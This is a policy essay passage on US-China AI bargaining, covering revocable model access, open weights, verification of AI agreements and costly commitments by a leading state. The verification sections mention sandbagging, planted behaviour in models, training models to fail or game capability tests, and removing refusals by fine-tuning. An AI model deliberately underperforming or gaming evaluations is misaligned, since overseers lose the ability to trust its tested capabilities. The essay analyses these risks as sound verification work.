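In the acceptance rule, anything the recipient can keep lowers L, the loss if the deal goes bad. Revocable access leaves L high, and it may have the same weakness as money in a race. Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader could let its rival use the technology without explaining how it works. They don't model this, but the rival's own knowledge would grow slowly or not at all, so the leader would eventually have little reason to continue the deal. The rival might delay that by training its own models on the answers it got from the leader's models.

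Countries outside the AI race face a similar problem. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that schemes built around American or Chinese interests will probably concentrate power further and leave recipients dependent. They suggest a country such as India could use its huge market to demand the means to build advanced systems at home as well as the right to use foreign ones.

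### Access that Washington can switch off

Events in June 2026 showed how easily access can be withdrawn. Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

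The order was an export control. Until then, almost all American export controls on AI had covered chips. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the United States had enforced an export control on access to an AI model. It isn't clear that the law treats remote use as an export, because the weights stay on the company's servers and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreign remote access.

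Even the reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it seemed to be about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the flaw was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another claim, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

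The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter to block the reported technique. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations the government had approved, and was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. It also reported that every model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most worrying result. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it was right, the controls kept little from a determined attacker.

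The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. There is also no sign that Washington was trying to coerce a foreign government. But a foreign company that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost access to it within hours, for a reason unrelated to the company's conduct. War on the Rocks warned that every unpredictable pause could push developers, businesses and governments towards Chinese models.

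American control has also become less visible. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a wide release in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account by Adam Conner, says the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases in August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said outsiders could not tell whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) republished a CNBC report that the administration was deciding who got the newest models, though a White House official had denied approving companies' releases.

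The United States wants other countries to adopt its AI. President Trump signed an executive order promoting AI exports in July 2025 (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The resulting American AI Exports Program offers allies and partners packages that combine chips, data centre equipment, AI models and applications. A buyer can keep the hardware but may need American permission or cooperation for new chips, updates and access to the latest models. Buying everything from one country also makes it harder to replace any single part.

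On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department repeated its commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The same announcement introduced a rule that stopped foreign data centres from serving Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there would divert them. It took effect four days later.

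The new requirement for the five countries exempts companies with American headquarters or parents, if the exporter reports the sales. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Washington has a reason to favour American companies, since it can supervise them more easily, but the exemption steers Malaysians towards renting computing power that Washington can cut off rather than owning chips that it can't easily take back.

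These episodes are at most indirect evidence of how China would respond to a negotiated offer, since American developers officially don't serve users in China, although many Chinese researchers use the models through foreign intermediaries. The episodes are better evidence of what a friendly country should expect, and a rival could hardly expect more reliable access than a friend gets.

### Copies that the supplier can't recall

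Chinese developers have often supplied AI in the opposite way, by publishing their models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download a copy and run it without contacting China. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Airbnb reportedly uses a Chinese open model for customer service.

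A downloaded copy still works if relations break down, but it becomes outdated and may contain planted behaviour that the recipient's tests have missed. Suppose access to a regularly updated model is worth 10 a year, with a 20% chance each year that the supplier will cut it off for good. A copy is also worth 10 in the first year, but loses 30% of its value each year as newer models overtake it. Over five years, access is worth about 34 on average and the copy about 28. The copy is worth more if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 30%.

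The average doesn't account for when a cutoff happens. A supplier is most likely to cut off a rival in a crisis, when the rival most needs the technology. A military planner may therefore prefer a somewhat outdated model that will certainly run to an excellent one that the supplier could cut off.

The recipient has no guarantee of a newer version either. In July 2026, MacCarthy reported that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. An American company that relied on a Chinese model might have to switch to another developer for the next one. But it could keep using and modifying the copy it had, so it would lose much less than if a service disappeared overnight.

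Publishing a model's weights is also a weak basis for a deal with a rival. Everyone gets the model whether or not they promise anything in return, so the supplier can only threaten to withhold the next one. The weights also don't include all the methods and data used to make them, so a recipient may be able to use the model for years without learning how to build a better one.

### The leader's objection

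A leading state may refuse to share power because the recipient could use it against the leader. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing can spread dangerous capabilities or make competition less safe. According to MacCarthy, American officials suspected that Chinese users could turn American models against vital infrastructure in the United States, and Chinese leaders worry that Americans could use China's models against Chinese networks. Critics of an earlier exchange, cited in *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, think that sharing peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint has done more harm than good.

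One reply is that the rival would acquire the knowledge anyway. In the Stafford and Trager example, a rival advances about four steps every ten periods whether it does its own research or accepts the deal, so on average the leader gives away nothing that the rival wouldn't have discovered by itself. But this assumes that the rival is as good at research as the leader. If a shortage of chips held it to two steps every ten periods, sharing would double its progress. So the more American export controls slow China down, the more Washington would give up by sharing.

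The leader could also share only older knowledge, which keeps it ahead. This reassures the leader if its safety depends on its lead, but less so if the technology is dangerous in itself. An AI model that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software is a threat even if the leader has a better model. Delaying the rival's access helps if the leader uses the time to repair those weaknesses. Anthropic followed a similar order with Mythos 5, giving it first to a small group of partners for defensive work.

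A more cautious leader might share only things that are hard to use as weapons, such as new medicines or better disaster warnings. A rival would probably accept them, but they wouldn't help it race, so they couldn't preserve the threat that gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Any knowledge that did preserve the threat would worry the leader, because it would help the rival if the deal collapsed.

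The two sides could reduce this conflict by moving in stages. The rival would pause its programme but keep its laboratories, computers and staff, much as Iran kept its centrifuges, and the leader would begin by sharing less sensitive knowledge. For a while, the rival could still threaten to resume racing, relying mostly on what it already had. But if the leader took a step each period and shared nothing useful for racing, the rival in the earlier example would go from two steps behind to four in two periods, and keeping its laboratories open would then no longer give it any leverage.

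## How could a leading state show what it is doing at home?

A deal to share AI knowledge in return for restraint works only while the rival can tell how far ahead the leader is. To reassure the rival, the leader has to support two claims. One is that its declared AI systems lack threatening capabilities, or that it will not use any such capabilities they have. The other is that it has no undeclared systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of computing power.

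The second claim, that there are no secret data centres, is harder to prove. Inspectors know where to find a declared data centre, but to rule out a secret one they have to search a whole country. If they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret project, and a search would find such a project only 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an unsuccessful search lowers the rival's estimate only to about 15%. Inspecting the declared sites, even perfectly, might not lower it at all.

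A state that wants to cheat will do it where the checks are weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of secret projects, the state will choose a secret project and face a 30% risk of being caught.

The first claim also includes a negative, that a model lacks some ability. A test can show that a model can break into a bank's network, but a model that fails the test may still have the ability. The testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The claim that the leader will not use a capability is a promise, which no test can verify.

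Even a recipient that only wants a fair share of the benefits may need both claims. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring a developer to share its best-performing model with other countries. To check that the shared model is the best, an outsider has to know about all the developer's other models.

### Counting chips and metering power

Most proposals start with chips because chips are physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm onto a drive, but thousands of AI chips need a building and a large power supply.

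Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. An accurate count would limit how much computing power a state could hide, but it would not show what the chips are doing. Even a small undercount could hide several large-scale AI projects, which Baker and colleagues define as those using thousands of high-end chips for several months. In a country with 2 million chips, a 1% undercount would miss 20,000.

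New chips are the easiest to count, because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Smuggled chips and those sold before the register began are harder to trace, and a country with its own chip factories could leave some of their output unregistered. States can already roughly estimate one another's chip totals from satellite images and intelligence, without cooperation.

Electricity use is a poor way to find a secret site. An H200 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts, plus cooling. A large aluminium smelter uses several hundred megawatts, so a cluster that size could go unnoticed among ordinary industrial demand.

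Power meters are more useful inside a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues describe sensors attached to the servers that would let inspectors estimate how much computing the chips did. If the operator's declared work accounts for only 80% of it, the inspectors can ask about the rest. But with a 5% margin of error, a site with 100,000 chips could still hide the work of 5,000. Engineers could fit the sensors to existing chips, but they first need better ways to predict how much power a given task should use, and server enclosures that nobody can open unnoticed.

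### Inspectors and insiders

On-site inspection can confirm that a building contains the declared number of chips and that the seals are intact. It has the longest record of any method, because nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. But an inspector looking at servers can't see whether they are answering customers' questions or training a model to attack power grids.

Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues recommend rely on people, because staff know what work is being done. These methods are whistleblower programmes, employee interviews and ordinary spying. They need little new technology, so they could start soonest, and they can help expose secret sites as well as misuse of declared ones.

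Whether insiders expose a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 500 people work on the project and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. A government would also choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real figures could be much lower. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people, which would make insider reporting less effective just as it became more important.

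### Checking what a developer trained

A developer could keep a record of how it trained each model, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. During training, it would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, so that it couldn't change the files later without their noticing. The inspectors would choose parts of the training at random, rerun them on computers they trusted, and check whether the results matched the record.

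Suppose the developer has faked ten of the 1,000 segments in its training record. Inspectors who rerun 100 segments have about a 65% chance of finding at least one fake. Rerunning 300 raises the chance to 97% but takes almost a third as much computing as the original training.

Such a record could show that a model came from the declared data and code. It can't reveal a second model trained on other chips, and a developer might design data that looks innocent but teaches the model something forbidden. Repeated training runs can also differ slightly for harmless reasons, so inspectors need to know how much difference to allow.

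Other versions would record the work as it happens. Devices on the cables between chips could capture the data passing through, or the chips themselves could keep signed logs. The logs would give the clearest view, and some of the necessary security features are already common in chips. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust logs produced by an American chip. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade both kinds of technical check until engineers make substantial progress.

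Once inspectors know which model they have, they can test it. The leader won't hand over the weights, and the rival may not want to reveal its questions, because they show what it fears and the leader could train the model to fail them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest running the test in a data centre that both sides have checked, using software that releases only the results they agreed to share. This would establish how one declared model performed on one set of questions. It would still miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and it might miss what the model could do when combined with other models or tools.

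Harack and colleagues think that states can't yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. This view rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Even after the five years, they expect only limited verification of detailed rules on AI in weapons. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing and accept that smaller projects might escape verification. Both groups published in July 2025, and both estimates depend on equipment that somebody still has to build and try to break.

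### When inspection reveals too much

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would show one country that another was following the rules while keeping both countries' most important secrets safe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that this is hard to do. A rival needs enough access to be sure that the inspected state isn't cheating, but the same access may show the rival where that state is weak, what to steal and what to bomb. If the rival needs more access than the inspected state can safely allow, there is no deal, even if both would be glad to stop arming.

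Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons by the end of 1991, yet it obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, partly because it feared they would help the United States find Saddam Hussein and his security forces. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. Stalin's objection to inspectors in 1946 fits this pattern too.

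A full list of AI data centres would help an enemy choose targets, and Katzke and Futerman think a state might attack data centres if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Inspections could also give someone a chance to steal model weights. The leader has more to lose from theft, while the weaker state has more reason to fear an attack.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish the two uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes far more than the forbidden activity when the technology is deeply integrated. Cooperation should therefore be hardest when both are true. They scored modern weapons technologies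 on both scales and found strong support for this in the record of arms control. The scores depend partly on judgement, and technologies differ in other ways, such as how useful they are in war.

AI looks like one of the hard cases because the same chips and often the same models serve banks, hospitals and armies. But Katzke and Futerman argue that outsiders could verify the absence of a project to build superintelligence, because it would look very different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy.

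The most advanced American models come from companies that sell them to the public, not from special government facilities, and those companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and serve customers. An inspector would find it hard to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary business. One solution is to apply the same rules to every large use of AI chips, so that inspectors don't need to separate civilian uses from military ones. This would make violations easier to define, but it would also open much more of the economy to inspection and so increase the risk of exposing secrets.

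### What nuclear inspectors learned

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but only a few attempts at serious cheating are known, and a successful one might still be undetected.

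Earlier systems failed to prove that states were hiding nothing. The IAEA originally concentrated on the sites that governments declared. Iraq accepted its inspections and came close to a bomb by working in places the inspectors did not visit. After the 1991 war exposed the programme, governments agreed on stronger rules, and in 1997, 40 years after its founding, the agency adopted a model agreement that gave inspectors more information and wider access. The agency still relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where else to look.

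Nuclear inspections expanded in steps. Inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before inspections of their long-range ones. Baker therefore suggests starting with a limited system for AI whose powers governments can expand quickly if a crisis changes their minds.

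Baker is fairly optimistic that governments would accept the intrusion. Nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting large AI data centres need not cost more than nuclear inspection does. The nuclear precedent is less reassuring about disclosure, because each superpower also had submarines that no inspector could locate, and a state that disclosed all its data centres might have no comparable hidden reserve.

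Some methods of nuclear verification have no equivalent in AI. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, and a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but training a model does neither. A country needs months or years to build a secret enrichment plant, while an operator can switch a data centre to a different task within minutes. AI also changes too fast for a verification system that takes 40 years to mature.

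Catching a violation doesn't stop it, either. The United States detected that Russia was developing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied the violation and kept the missile, and the treaty ended in 2019.

### Who checks the checking tools?

When a device inspects a rival's data centre, the host could rig it to report that all is well, and the inspector could rig it to send back secrets. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had spied this way in Iraq, using the equipment that relayed pictures from the United Nations' cameras to intercept military communications without telling the United Nations. Bucknall and colleagues' warning about backdoors in jointly built infrastructure also applies to inspection devices.

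Random selection gives some protection against rigged devices. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors install one at random in the data centre and take five of the others apart. If the host has rigged only one, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors install it. Rigging more doesn't help the host, because the inspectors become more likely to find a rigged one. The host can use the same method to check devices that the inspectors supply.

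This works only if taking a device apart reveals the trick, which is far from certain with a modern chip. Both sides would be better off using simple components and published designs, even if these are slower. Baker and colleagues list reliably matching a finished chip to its design as an unsolved problem.

A large lead in AI makes this problem worse. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) notes that models such as Claude Mythos have found security flaws that experts missed for decades. A leading state might use its better model to find a flaw in a jointly built device and keep it secret. Its rival could be right to worry about this even after helping to design the device and inspecting every part.

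### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China are far from installing devices in each other's data centres. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Later that year, the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

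When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no details, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the governments announced that they had established the dialogue and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost the same except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according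 to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

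Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither account describes any exchange of testing methods or any way for either side to check what the other is doing.

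The incident channel could still be useful. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted in the article on Chinese experts, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A quick message might prevent that, if the other side believes it. Sharing test methods could also be the kind of modest start Baker recommends. But a state can do both without revealing anything about its secret projects.

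Chinese explanations of the mistrust focus on American motives. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected the United States to tighten its controls further. It did so three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept being "folded passively" into technology-review rules that the United States had written alone. China would probably object in the same way to an American-designed inspection system for Chinese data centres, unless Chinese inspectors could visit American ones.

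Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Officials who believe this will be slow to let Chinese inspectors near a model's weights. Singer, who supports the talks, would limit them to extreme risks and reject any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He would also bar each side from explaining how it gets models to disclose sensitive data.

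Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He may have been sincere, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the dialogue is meant to make American dominance safer rather than limit it.

### What would an agreed limit measure?

Even a trusted inspection system is useful only if it checks compliance with a meaningful rule. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They addressed the proposal to laboratories, but governments would need some similar measure for a treaty.

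OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as the yardstick, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The measure would suit a confidential test because the inspectors could use a secret text and the computer would need to release only one figure.

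Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and being rewarded for success.

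A model with a perplexity of 8 could be trained for months to break into computer networks and become much more dangerous without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the perplexity limit could also deliberately train its model to predict text slightly worse. Inspectors could measure both models perfectly and report that neither had passed the limit.

Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, but his objection doesn't depend on that. It fits a warning from Baker and colleagues that verifying a technical rule, such as a cap on the computing used for training, doesn't establish that the rule reduces the danger. Kaplan's article also gives a reason to doubt that kind of cap. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated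 the amount. Counting chips would therefore have been a poor way for a rival to judge Anthropic's progress.

Governments could instead test models for the abilities they fear, such as breaking into networks or helping to design weapons. These tests measure the danger more directly, but they have to be revised often as models improve, and both governments would have to accept them as fair. Experts from the two countries would first have to compare their methods, which is the exchange Bessent said he expected in November.

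## What could bind a state that will later be far stronger?

A rival that had inspected every American data centre would know a good deal about what American AI can do now, but it would still have to guess what a later American government would do with much stronger AI. To settle that worry, the United States would have to accept binding limits while other states still have some leverage over it, and those limits would have to last after that leverage is gone.

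Patell and Guest examine how the United States might bind itself to *restraint*, meaning that it would not threaten another country's survival even if American AI made that easy. The promise is narrow, since a restrained leader could still grow much richer than its rivals and bargain hard with them. The argument for it also rests on self-interest, because the United States would suffer heavy losses in a preventive war even if it won. There is some precedent, as Washington sometimes arranged its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep a crisis stable when it could have arranged them to win a war.

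### Four ways to pay for a promise

Promises are easy to make, so one may need a cost behind it to be credible. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies such costs by when the sender incurs them and whether its later conduct changes them.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example for a promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | An expensive goodwill gesture |
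| Instalment | Later | No | Yearly payments that it can't cancel |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A refundable deposit |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

Quek was mainly interested in threats. A state that builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory pays a sunk cost to build it and takes on instalment costs to run it. The cost of bomb shelters is reducible, because they save money and lives if the state goes to war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea of a reducible cost, so that the leader recovers its money by leaving its rivals alone.

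In December 2017 Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory and sent a signal whose cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only at 10, while reducible costs also did so at 2. This is mildly encouraging for deposits, but the participants were judging threats from imaginary countries, none of which was about to become globally dominant.

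Patell and Guest's model suggests that the first two kinds of cost do nothing to make a promise of restraint credible. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war. An aggressive leader would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage, and a restrained one would gain nothing.

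Suppose the leader can avoid a war only by sacrificing something as a gesture. A restrained leader will give up as much as 10. An aggressive leader will give up as much as 110, because peace now also preserves its chance of taking 100 later. It will therefore match any gesture a restrained leader is willing to make, and only an aggressive leader would sacrifice 50. Instalments have the same defect, since the leader owes them whether it attacks or not.

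A penalty for breaking the promise is different. An aggressive leader that exploits its advantage gets 100 minus the penalty, and one that holds back gets nothing, so it holds back if

penalty ≥ gain from exploitation

The same condition applies to a deposit. With a penalty of 100 or more, both kinds of leader sign and behave, so the rival never finds out which kind it faced and doesn't need to know.

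The penalty has to be larger still to expose an aggressive leader. In this example, an aggressive leader would reveal itself by refusing a penalty of 110 and fighting at once, but only if it also thought that leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as the war.

In the model, somebody always collects the penalty. If the leader thinks the chance of collection is only one in two, the penalty has to be 200, and if it is one in twenty, the penalty has to be 2,000. A state with a decisive strategic advantage is almost by definition hard to collect from. This is the main reason to prefer a deposit, which someone else already holds, to relying on the state's reputation, which would require other countries to punish it afterwards.

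### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest begin with measures that need little or no new technology. They hope that several together might be enough, though each is weak alone.

The easiest option is diplomacy. Years of regular talks would give a rival some evidence of what American officials want, and would let those officials find out whether anyone believed their promises. They could also point to uses of AI that help everyone, such as curing diseases. But private assurances are easy to give, and an aggressive government would give the same ones.

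A second measure is for AI developers to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to their model specifications or constitutions, the documents that set out how they want their models to behave. The United States has already promised this respect in the United Nations Charter. Developers could then train their models to refuse requests that violate it. But users often find ways round a model's refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove the refusals by further training. The American government could presumably obtain weights from American companies. A rule in a model's constitution would therefore restrain a junior officer much better than it would restrain a president.

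Internal rules on use could make removing the sovereignty rule slower and more visible. The government could limit who has access to a model without it, require an audit whenever someone removes it, and allow changes to the specification only through a public process. These rules would create some friction and embarrassment, but a determined administration could accept both. Extra spending on making models follow their specifications would prove little, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

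New weapons based on AI would probably begin in *special access programmes*, the Pentagon's most secret projects. For some of these, the defense secretary can waive normal reporting and inform only a few people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending such waivers for weapons derived from AI, and declaring that the United States would use these weapons only in response to aggression. Foreign governments still couldn't see what the Pentagon reported to Congress. The announcement might also alarm them, by suggesting that the Pentagon was developing such weapons.

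War powers are the most substantial item in the package. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without asking. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 didn't count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A law that required the president to consult Congress before any first strike would give opponents a chance to object, and would make a broken promise more politically damaging at home.

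A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. Covert action is another gap, since a president can limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders, or give none and explain later. Congress didn't pass the 2014 bill or two later ones. Even a good law would only require a president to persuade Congress, which might itself favor permanent supremacy.

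How much the measures above achieve depends on how worried the rival was initially. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall risk is 10%, twice the 5% that would justify a preventive war in the earlier example. If the measures halved the chance that Washington would use its advantage this way to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 5%, just low enough to avoid war. But if new AI systems later convinced the rival that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would certainly get it, the overall risk would rise to 20%, four times the level that would justify war.

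### Deposits that a leader would lose

If promises and laws aren't enough, the United States could hand over something valuable. For example, it could place an asset in escrow with a third party, which would return it only if the United States kept its word. Patell and Guest stress that escrow and the other devices in this group are speculative, and that Washington is very unlikely to accept them today.

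The first problem is that a deposit worth 10% of a country's national income will be worth only 1% once its economy has grown tenfold. At 25% growth a year, which some people expect from advanced AI, that would take a little over ten years.

As the leader's economy grows, a fixed deposit continues to deter it only if the deposit still exceeds what the leader could gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose the leader's national income is 100 and the deposit is 10. If the prize is a disputed territory worth 8, and its value stays the same, the deposit still exceeds the gain when income reaches 1,000. But if the prize is control of a world economy that grows along with the leader's, the gain rises from 8 to 80, and a deposit of 10 is no longer enough to deter the leader.

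The leader could add to the deposit as it grew. But it would have to choose to make each payment, and it could stop once it no longer feared anybody. A missed payment would at least warn the rival, though the warning would help only if the rival was still strong enough to act on it. Patell and Guest also mention depositing things that growth doesn't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The original Declaration of Independence, for example, would hold its value, but an aggressive president might still be willing to lose it in exchange for control of the world.

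The date of return is a second problem, because a leader that gets its deposit back in 2040 could keep its promises until then and break them afterwards. Patell and Guest's best answer is for the United States to keep a large share of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could use them remotely for as long as it liked, so it would never need them back. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Iran found that its part-ownership of Eurodif was worth little because the plant was in France. An escrow would deliberately put the United States in the same position.

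If the agreement fixed the share of chips held abroad rather than the number, the deposit would grow with American computing power, but inspectors would then have to count the chips in the United States as well. The host would also have to be brave enough to act against the strongest country in the world within hours, and to resist bribes and threats until then. A very brave host could also threaten to cut off the chips for its own purposes.

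Finally, the leader might take its deposit back by force. If the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, the leader would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment. That is harder than striking one, but it may not stop a state with a decisive advantage.

### Weapons that can't strike first

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons built so that they can be used only for defence. Such a weapon would unlock only if it detected an attack. Permissive action links, nuclear-weapon locks that the United States once shared with the Soviet Union, show that engineers can lock a weapon reliably. But those locks prevent officers from using a weapon without authorisation, whereas an active shield would have to prevent the government that owns it from using it to attack.

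A rival would need to know that the lock was real, that nobody had removed it, and that the leader had no large stock of ordinary weapons elsewhere. Both sides would also have a reason to fool the sensors, since the leader might fake an attack on itself to release its weapons, and the rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each government would argue for a test it secretly knew how to beat.

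Simpler limits may work better. A missile that disables itself on entering Chinese airspace only has to determine its location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. But even this limit could cause trouble if the missile used GPS, which depends on satellites that belong to the American military.

A missile interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles passes the test for an active shield, but Soviet leaders at the Reykjavik summit feared such a system. A state could attack with other weapons and use the shield to block retaliation, so active shields would reassure a rival only if they replaced most of the leading state's offensive weapons.

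### Automatic penalties

An automatic penalty removes the need for a third party. If sensors detected that the United States had struck first, a mechanism would lock or destroy important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres.

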